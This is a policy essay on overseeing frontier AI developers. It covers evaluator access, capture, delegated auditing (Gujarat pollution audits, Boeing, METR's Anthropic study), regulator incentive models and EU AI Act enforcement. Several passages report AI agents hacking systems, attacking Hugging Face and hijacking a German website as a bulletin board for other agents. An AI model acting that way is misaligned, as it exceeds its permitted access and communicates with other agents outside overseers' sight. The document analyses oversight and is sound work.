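An honest agency may have a good reason to go easy on a developer that controls its access to models. Suppose early access lets the agency find five serious flaws in each new model, the developer fixes them, and it plans to release four models next year. A harsh public report would get four neglected flaws fixed but add 30 percentage points to the chance that the developer ends early access. The expected loss is 30 percent of 20 fixes, or six, which is more than the four gained. A director who cares only about safety would therefore keep quiet, even if nobody had offered a favour or a job.

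The calculation leaves out how silence affects the developer. A developer that learns the agency always keeps quiet has less reason to fix problems it is told about in private, which reduces the benefit that justified the silence. A legal right of access removes most of the agency's dilemma over whether to keep quiet.

No public evidence shows that CAISI or UK AISI has softened a finding to protect its access. Both have found flaws in leading companies' products, and the companies have acknowledged them. But developers had already fixed most of these flaws, and fixed flaws are the least embarrassing to publish. A finding that a developer disputed or refused to act on would be a better test of their independence.

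In 2025 CAISI published a highly critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test them and couldn't lose access by criticizing them. Its public comments about its American partners have been much gentler. Fear of losing access could explain the difference, but so could the government's wish to promote American AI, or real differences between the models.

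METR's experience is evidence against this. It publicly criticised OpenAI for limiting its testing of o3, and OpenAI responded that it was exploring ways to share more data. METR later published findings about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, because it involves one complaint by one private group, and a more cautious evaluator would not have complained publicly. Still, developers also take a risk if they exclude a respected tester after an unfavourable report, because doing so would look like an admission that the report was right.

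An agency could, with little extra work, let outsiders check whether it softened a report for the developer. It could file each draft with an independent body before showing it to the developer, and publish a list of the developer's requested changes once the model is public. If the agency accepted corrections of fact but kept its conclusions, the record would show that it had not softened the report.

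### Evaluators inside the companies

A tester who sees a model only for a few weeks before launch will miss most of what happens inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that they left open who would pay the evaluators, what the evaluators could see and whom they would report to. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that circulated in Congress late in the year, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies.

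The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used resident inspectors since the late 1970s and generally keeps at least two at each nuclear power site. Federal rules require the plant to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The commission normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site to preserve their objectivity.

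Resident inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years while inspectors worked at the site. The commission's inspector general later concluded that the commission had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection largely to spare its owner the expense. The commission's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, moving the residents more often would not have helped, because the decision to wait came from headquarters.

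Banking offers a more worrying precedent. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest US banks, with teams of examiners who each focus on a single bank. After the financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. His 2009 report, based on interviews with the Fed's staff, described supervisors as too deferential to the banks, which made them less forceful in looking for problems and following them up. One employee recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks.

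Beim's report is good evidence of cultural capture, because people inside the agency described it and had little to gain by doing so. But the report can't show how much of the deference came from working closely with bankers. Staff also told Beim that they feared contradicting their superiors and that the search for consensus weakened their conclusions, and both problems could have arisen without close contact with banks.

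Carmen Segarra's case suggests that the problem outlasted the report. The New York Fed hired her in 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs, where she concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change the finding, and the Fed fired her in 2012. The Fed denied that her finding was the reason, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right about Goldman. In recordings she had made secretly, which became public in 2014, colleagues discussed how to raise concerns without offending the bank.

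Given this record, embedding evaluators is worth trying, but they should not write the final judgement alone. A second team that never works inside the company could read their notes and decide what to publish. The embedded evaluators could then build the trust they need to get information, while the second team would have no friendships to protect. The agency should also record any disagreement between the two teams, since both Beim and Segarra described doubts that disappeared as they moved up the hierarchy.

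Rotation is harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear power, because an evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may know the design of an unreleased model, whereas an inspector who moves between reactors carries few secrets that a competitor would pay for. It would be safer to send evaluators back to the agency's office for a year between companies. With two evaluators at each of six developers and two-year postings, six people would finish each year and spend the next at the office. The scheme would need about 18 people, half the EU safety unit's staff in July 2026. Seven-year postings would require fewer people, but each would last through many generations of models and give the evaluator plenty of time to adopt the company's outlook.

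Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A law that puts government evaluators inside companies should state what employees may tell them. Otherwise, the evaluators could have access to the offices and still learn very little.

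### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about this kind of access. The weights of a frontier model are very expensive to produce, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Each extra copy gives spies another target, and a helpful-only version is even more dangerous. An official who has learned a company's training methods may also later work for its rival.

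The simplest way to protect a model's weights is to leave them on the developer's computers and let the agency test the model over a secure connection. The developer may be able to watch the tests, however, which is why the EU's power to switch off logging matters. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, for example, may contain government secrets that the developer's staff are not allowed to see.

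Software may eventually protect both sides. CAISI has agreed to research privacy-preserving evaluation with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computing between organisations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Such methods generally run one party's test on the other party's model and reveal only an agreed result. This should work well for a fixed set of questions, but less well for skilled attackers, who need to see how the model responds before deciding what to try next. For the most dangerous subjects, a classified facility is probably still the better choice.

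In formal EU proceedings, the European Commission can make a company identify its business secrets, justify the claim for each document and supply a version that others may read. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential under its July rules. This prevents a company from hiding an embarrassing test result by marking every page confidential. If the Commission wants to disclose something the company calls secret, it must give the company a week to object. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must protect what they see, and the developer may challenge their independence.

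Under voluntary agreements, a developer can withhold material from CAISI without justifying its secrecy, so CAISI has to make the case for access. CAISI could ask each partner to list what it has withheld, with a one-line reason for each item. The list would reveal no secrets, and testers could state in their report which conclusions they couldn't reach without the missing material.

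## Private evaluators and auditors paid by the companies

An agency that cannot test every frontier model itself can use delegated oversight, in which private auditors or the company's own staff carry out the checks and officials look mainly at the results. Private auditors can outbid the civil service for engineers and expand as fast as the industry does, and AI developers pay for the work instead of taxpayers.

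The company being audited usually picks the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year. Financial audits and most credit ratings work this way. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to report what the client hopes to hear, and a reputation for leniency may bring in new clients. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

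### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private environmental auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably inventing the numbers. Yet the safeguards appeared strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

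Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
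- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

In 29 percent of audits under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously low one. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

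About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest reports would have reduced pollution less if the regulator had not acted on them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the results held when the researchers compared the same firm's reports under the two systems. The false reports therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest firms. This suggests that certificates and time limits, which Gujarat already had, do little while the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

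The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. A more serious problem for AI is that two honest experts might disagree about whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, so it would be much harder to show that an auditor was wrong about that than about a pollution reading. A second engineer can repeat the reading and compare the two numbers, and an AI agency could do the same with a score on a fixed test.

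### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Governments sometimes delegate checks on a company to its own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers certify on its behalf that parts of a design meet its rules. At Boeing, these employees were called authorised representatives, and the company selected, paid and managed them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated, and its Democratic majority published a final report in September 2020.

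The House inquiry found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake and called the outcome catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew about the result, but the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

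In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing's representatives, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The inquiry also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign them advisers from its own staff. Companies may not interfere with these employees' work or stop them from talking to the FAA, and supervisors who pressure them risk civil penalties. The FAA must also review new safety-critical features before it delegates decisions about them.

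Boeing still pays these employees, however. In 2024, an expert panel created by the 2020 act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs. Safety staff at frontier developers are in a weaker position. They run many of the tests that official reports depend on, but they do not act for a regulator and have no adviser at one to call when a manager disagrees with them.

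### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers for its work. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year. But developers give METR free access to their models, which it needs for its evaluations and research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

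In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The answer matters for safety because an AI system that helps build its successors could produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

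Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of its access to Anthropic. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, and records of how much code the company produced and how much it spent on running AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 important employees, though some sensitive topics were off limits and Anthropic withheld a few items. Outsiders could not have learned most of this information from a released model.

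In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose how much they depended on missing material. It acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

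Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers cannot tell whether the deleted passages also contained something embarrassing.

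METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Anthropic's own public estimates had been lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that it did not yet believe AI assistance had doubled the speed of its research. Mowshowitz reports that the document released with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published its findings, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A similar document for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR calculated 1.9 from test scores, and Infobae attributes the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 to METR's inclusion of models that Anthropic had not released.

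These figures do not all measure the same thing, and the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8). McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The larger disagreement was over what those conclusions implied. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

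METR has criticised Anthropic before and kept its access. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

METR has acknowledged that depending on the companies' goodwill affected its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR disclosed in it that any of them could have dropped out without the public learning of it. The need for good relations affected how hard METR resisted redactions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary caution, but a tester with a legal right of access would have had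 less reason to be so careful about redactions and comparisons.

Anthropic offered better terms in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without the company's approval, and Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

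METR is so far the only evaluator with these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the middle tier can also publish without approval, while those in the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrower reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic can therefore block a lowest-tier evaluator's findings about whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. It also decides which evaluators belong in which tier.

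### Laws that require an audit

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028.

The effect will depend on what "independent" means in practice. In US company accounting, reforms have restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients, but the client still hires the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory auditor rotation, without success. If the Illinois audits follow the accounting model, developers will be able to look for a lenient auditor, much as plants did in Gujarat.

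The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's draft federal bill, would have CAISI oversee the licensed auditors, or verification bodies, that would inspect large developers every six months. CAISI cannot currently compel developers to do anything, so control over who may inspect them would considerably increase its power.

The scheme would also make better use of a small staff. Suppose the law covered six developers, which would mean 12 inspections a year, and a full inspection took 80 person-weeks, as a full model evaluation does. If each evaluator had 22 weeks a year for this work, CAISI would need about 44 evaluators to do all the inspections itself, but only about nine to repeat a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat.

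Because there are only 12 inspections a year, CAISI should repeat a fifth of the tests in each one, instead of repeating two or three whole inspections, so that no auditor can escape a check. CAISI should choose the tests only after the auditor has filed its results, so that the auditor has to do all of them properly.

### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose giving private bodies a larger role, an idea they first published in 2019. Under their proposal, the government sets a target outcome, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators, which write detailed requirements, monitor their clients and penalise violations. The regulators compete with one another, and the government audits them and sets the rules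 of competition.

The proposal responds to two problems: officials struggle to translate laws into technical requirements quickly enough, and leaving the job to industry standards bodies lets unelected people make decisions about values. Hadfield and Clark would keep those decisions with governments and leave the methods to the market. They expect competition to produce better monitoring technology than the public sector would build, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Hadfield and Clark accept that the approach would not suit every case. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a regime would regulate.

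Private regulation seems to suit frontier AI less well than banking or cars. A government can compare private regulators by counting fraudulent payments or road accidents among their clients, but it cannot compare them on catastrophes that have not happened. A careless regulator and a careful one might both have perfect records for years, leaving clients little reason to choose between them except price and convenience.

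### Paying private regulators to be vigilant

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in high-quality testing, which is expensive. AI companies see this decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely. A regulator that does not invest catches no unsafe companies, but if one that invests is likely enough to catch them, companies do better by developing safely.

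In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to sustain good testing. When a regulator invests in good tests, companies behave safely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty to cover its costs. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies go back to taking risks.

Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays each regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. For example, good testing might cost $1 million per company and the government's payment might be $3 million.

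| Payment rule | Regulator invests and the company is safe | Regulator does not invest and the company is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | Loses $1 million | Earns nothing |
| Payment unless the regulator misses something | Earns $2 million | Earns nothing, if the government finds out |

The condition in the last cell is important. If the government discovers only one failure in five, a regulator that does no testing keeps the $3 million four times out of five and earns $2.4 million on average, which is more than it could earn by doing the work. In general, if g is the payment, c the cost of good testing and d the chance that the government discovers a failure, a regulator gains from investing only if

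d × g > c

If the government paid $3 million, it would have to discover more than a third of failures. If it could discover only a fifth, it would have to pay more than $5 million. In the model, larger payments can lead to excessive regulation when the risks turn out to be low.

The result only seems to contradict Laffont and Tirole's model, in which the agency earns a reward for disclosing proof of whether the firm is efficient by nature. Closer inspection does not change a firm's natural efficiency, but it can change a company's safety precautions. Good inspectors may therefore find very few faults, and a government that judges inspectors by the number of faults they find will eventually get worse ones.

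In the model, regulatory markets also do better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain. That finding deserves less weight because the model assumes 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, many more than frontier AI has, and matches companies with regulators instead of letting each company look for the most lenient one. The researchers stress that the government would still need a strong capacity to monitor the market.

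### Will auditors compete to be lenient?

Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, proposed a framework for voluntary private governance in 2025. The government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing their models. Ball thought several specialised bodies could adapt faster than one central regulator.

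An advantage of Ball's scheme is that developers would have a reason to avoid the laxest certifying body, because they would lose their legal protection if the government withdrew that body's licence for negligence. But the threat might not be credible if one body certified the three largest developers. Withdrawing its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, so the government might prefer to overlook its failings.

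The main objection, which Charlie Bullock raised against Anthropic's draft bill, is that auditors will compete to be the cheapest and least bothersome. This happened in Gujarat even though the system there included certificates, limits on repeat business and the threat of disqualification. The US savings banks that could choose their supervisor are a more ambiguous precedent, because the supervisor's leniency could have other explanations. Auditors could compete on quality if somebody whose judgement matters can recognise it. Insurers might recognise it if they had to pay for accidents, and a government might if it repeated some of the tests. A developer that mainly wants permission to launch has little reason to pay extra for a better audit.

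### Choosing, paying, re-checking and publishing

The arrangements in Gujarat, at Boeing and at Anthropic differ in who controls each part of the process.

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker? | Who pays? | Who re-checks the work? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Independent colleges | The plant and the regulator |
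| Boeing before the 2020 reform | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, in part | Boeing, and the FAA if someone told it |
| METR's November 2026 assessment | Anthropic | METR's donors | Nobody outside the two organisations | The public, without most of the main evidence |

For AI audits, the regulator should choose the auditor. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. But even with only three qualified auditors, it would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. Each auditor could stay for two years, long enough to learn how the company works, and then wait before auditing a rival, since it might compare the two companies' secrets. A developer could object to an auditor because of a documented conflict of interest, but not because the auditor is known to be strict.

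Auditors should be paid from a pool funded by every large developer, and their pay should not depend on what they find. The fee must also cover the cost of the work. In Gujarat, the usual fee was so low that an honest auditor would have lost money. Donations have worked well for METR, but legally required audits should not depend on whether philanthropists remain interested.

The organisation that repeats the tests should not compete with the auditors for clients. The colleges in Gujarat were suitable because they could never become the ordinary auditors of those plants. CAISI or UK AISI could repeat the tests for AI, using their own test questions and a direct connection to the model. They should use the results to decide which auditors receive further work, and judge auditors on accuracy, not on how many faults they report.

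Auditors should be free to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, since a company that can veto a report can keep an unfavourable one secret. Some evidence will have to stay confidential, including instructions for making weapons and methods that would help competitors. The auditor could give the full report to a government agency, which would publish a short statement on whether the confidential evidence supports the conclusions. If someone at CAISI had read all 100 pages of METR's report on Anthropic, the public would not have had to rely solely on METR's own account.

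## Cooperation, enforcement and public scrutiny

When a tester or auditor finds a fault, officials have to decide whether to help the developer fix it or punish the developer. Developers will volunteer less information if officials punish every fault, but if officials punish none, developers can promise improvements and carry on as before.

### The game behind responsive regulation

In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz described this problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other in any one round, although both would do better by cooperating. The American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite extended his model in *Tripartism* (1991). A firm can cooperate by respecting the purpose of the rules, or evade by looking for ways around them. An agency can be flexible, forgiving small breaches and allowing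 time for repairs, or strict, enforcing every rule to the letter.

The table gives invented payoffs for one round, such as the release of one model. The developer's payoffs are in millions of dollars, and the agency's measure public benefit on the same scale.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cooperates | Developer 70, agency 70 | Developer 0, agency 100 |
| Developer evades | Developer 100, agency 0 | Developer 40, agency 40 |

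If the developer and the agency play only once, the developer does better by evading, whether or not the agency is strict. The agency likewise does better by being strict, whether or not the developer evades. Each therefore gets 40, when each could have had 70 if both had cooperated.

Repetition can change this if the agency plays tit-for-tat, starting out flexible and then responding in each round to what the developer did in the previous one. A developer that always cooperates earns 70 in every round, while one that always evades earns 100 in the first round and 40 in each later round. The better choice depends on how much the developer values the future, which the model represents as δ. Scholz defined δ as the ordinary discount on later income multiplied by the probability of another round.

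Let R be the developer's payoff when both sides cooperate, T its payoff from evading a flexible agency, P its payoff from evading a strict one, and S its payoff from cooperating with a strict one. Steady cooperation is worth more than steady evasion if

R / (1 − δ) > T + δP / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ > (T − R) / (T − P)

In the example, δ must be above 30/60, or 0.5. A second condition, δ > (T − R) / (R − S), ensures that the developer cannot gain by alternating between evasion and cooperation. Here, δ need only be above 0.43 to meet it.

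Suppose a dollar earned at the next release is worth 95 cents today, and the developer is 90 percent sure that the agency will still have its powers by then. δ is then 0.855, and cooperation is worth $483 million in total, compared with $336 million for evasion. If the developer thinks the agency has only a 50 percent chance of keeping its powers, δ falls to 0.475, and evasion is worth slightly more than cooperation, at $136 million compared with $133 million. A developer that expects politicians to weaken its regulator soon therefore has a reason to start evading now.

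Tit-for-tat also depends on the agency noticing evasion. If it notices only a fraction q of evasions, δ × q has to exceed 0.5. With δ at 0.855, the agency must catch more than about 58 percent of evasions. If it could also fine the developer $60 million each time, it would need to catch only about 29 percent. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for some of the information asymmetry, but they would have to be enormous if the agency detected almost no evasion.

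### From persuasion to punishment

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) turned this reasoning into advice for agencies. It recommends a pyramid of responses, with persuasion at the base and increasingly severe penalties above it. The agency moves up when a firm resists and back down when the firm complies. The book argues that an agency with severe penalties in reserve will secure more compliance and rarely have to use them.

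A second pyramid ranks forms of regulation by how closely the government controls the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite place "enforced self-regulation" between self-regulation and detailed government rules. Under this approach, each firm writes its own rules, the government approves them, and officials step in if the firm fails to enforce them. California's SB 53 comes close to this, but it does not require an official to approve a developer's safety framework, so a developer could write a weak one and follow it.

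An enforcement pyramid fails when its top penalty is so drastic that companies don't believe regulators will use it. Suppose that withdrawing a popular model would cost its developer $5 billion, but would also cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on it. If the developer sees only a 1 percent chance that officials would do this, its expected cost is $50 million. A $500 million fine with a 30 percent chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $150 million, three times as much. An agency that can only talk or withdraw a model may therefore have little influence in ordinary cases.

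The approach also fails if an agency's severity follows politics instead of the firm's conduct. Ayres and Braithwaite report that the US workplace safety agency imposed no penalties above $100,000 in Ronald Reagan's first term, but 57 in his second, 14 of them above $1 million. They cite these figures to show that deregulation in the 1980s was less lasting than people thought. The figures also suggest why firms may not learn that cooperation leads to lighter treatment, since the same conduct could bring a warning one year and a large penalty a few years later.

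If officials mistake an accidentally late report for deliberate evasion and respond harshly, the developer may become defensive, which officials may then take as proof that they were right. An agency can reduce this risk by asking for an explanation before it escalates, though a developer that is stalling will also offer one.

### The EU's penalties and settlements

The EU AI Office has a nearly full enforcement pyramid. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use formal powers when these dialogues are not enough. The table shows the steps that follow if dialogue fails.

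| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request or evaluation | Demand documents, then test the model | It must give its reasons |
| Structured dialogue | Discuss remedies with the developer | Optional |
| Binding commitments | Make the developer's promises legally binding and close the matter | The developer must offer to reduce a systemic risk |
| Risk reduction | Require safeguards | An evaluation must first have raised serious concern |
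| Fine | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit the model's availability or take it off the market | The step must be necessary and appropriate |

The steps in the table do not have to happen in order. For example, the European Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules without first requiring safeguards. Its *Article 93* is the basis for the structured dialogue, the commitments, the safeguards and the withdrawal power. The article uses "systemic" to describe risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

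Binding commitments are probably the most useful step between talking and punishment. Christoph compares them to settlements in EU competition law, where a company promises to change its behaviour and the European Commission ends the case without finding that the company broke the law. The developer avoids a fine, and the public gets a remedy without years of litigation. Under the Commission's July rules, officials can reopen a case if the developer breaks its promises or gave misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. A settlement can still be too generous, and outsiders may struggle to tell because there is no finding of fault.

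The power to require safeguards will be harder to use, because it depends on an evaluation and the office has few people to carry one out. *Article 93* does not require an evaluation before a model is withdrawn, although judges would presumably expect strong evidence for so drastic a step. The Commission's July rules let it keep a model off the market temporarily, before formal proceedings begin, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. Developers are more likely to believe that the Commission would impose a temporary ban than a permanent one, since officials can lift a temporary ban once the problem is fixed.

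The European Commission can also fine a developer for obstructing an investigation. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for withholding information or access at 3 percent of turnover, the same as for other breaches, although Christoph puts it at 1 percent. A developer therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years from the end of the breach to impose the fine. Each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years plus any time spent in court.

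The Commission has shown that it will fine large technology companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But by Christoph's estimate, 3 percent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, so a legal maximum is a poor guide to what a company will pay. An investigation can also change a company's behaviour before any fine. Christoph recalls that the first proceedings under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year, yet platforms began to take the law more seriously.

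Under the Commission's guidelines, developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice receive more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and must supply more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, and Meta did not. Tit-for-tat starts with trust, so trusting signatories at first is reasonable under that strategy. But signatories have only promised to comply, and the strategy also requires the agency to stop trusting any that break the rules.

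So far the office seems to be responding to conduct. Mondaq reports that the companies that received its copyright requests had also stayed out of its informal dialogues. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies under the closest scrutiny, have both signed the code. *Article 101* requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but does not specify that they must reduce it. A developer that kept most of its commitments might deserve a smaller fine, and one that signed to gain trust and then evaded the code might deserve a larger one.

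### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic began with the companies' own reports. Commission officials said on 31 July 2026 that both companies had told them about the summer's hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were still considering then whether to follow up formally. By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against the two companies but had not opened them, and Bloomberg reported that they might not begin until January.

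In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other AI agents. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but a Commission spokesperson did not say exactly when, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The date matters because a company that reports an incident before journalists find it deserves more credit than one that reports it later.

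On 9 October Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that both companies had received binding requests for information, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission sent each company two requests and received their answers on 24 November, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and how each developer had changed its risk assessments since.

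In any proceedings, the companies could rely on the AI Act's exemption for testing. However, KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks from both developing and selling them.

The Commission has moved up one step in about four months, which seems reasonable given that it gained its powers only in August. It now faces an awkward choice about how to treat companies that reported their own failures. Suppose a failure would normally lead to a fine of €300 million, and the Commission would discover an unreported incident 40 percent of the time. A company that reports the incident would pay €300 million, while one that hides it would pay €120 million on average. For reporting to cost less than hiding, the Commission would have to cut the fine for companies that report to below €120 million, or raise it to more than €750 million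 for those that hide. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could not be fined more than €600 million, so the Commission would need to offer it some reduction for reporting.

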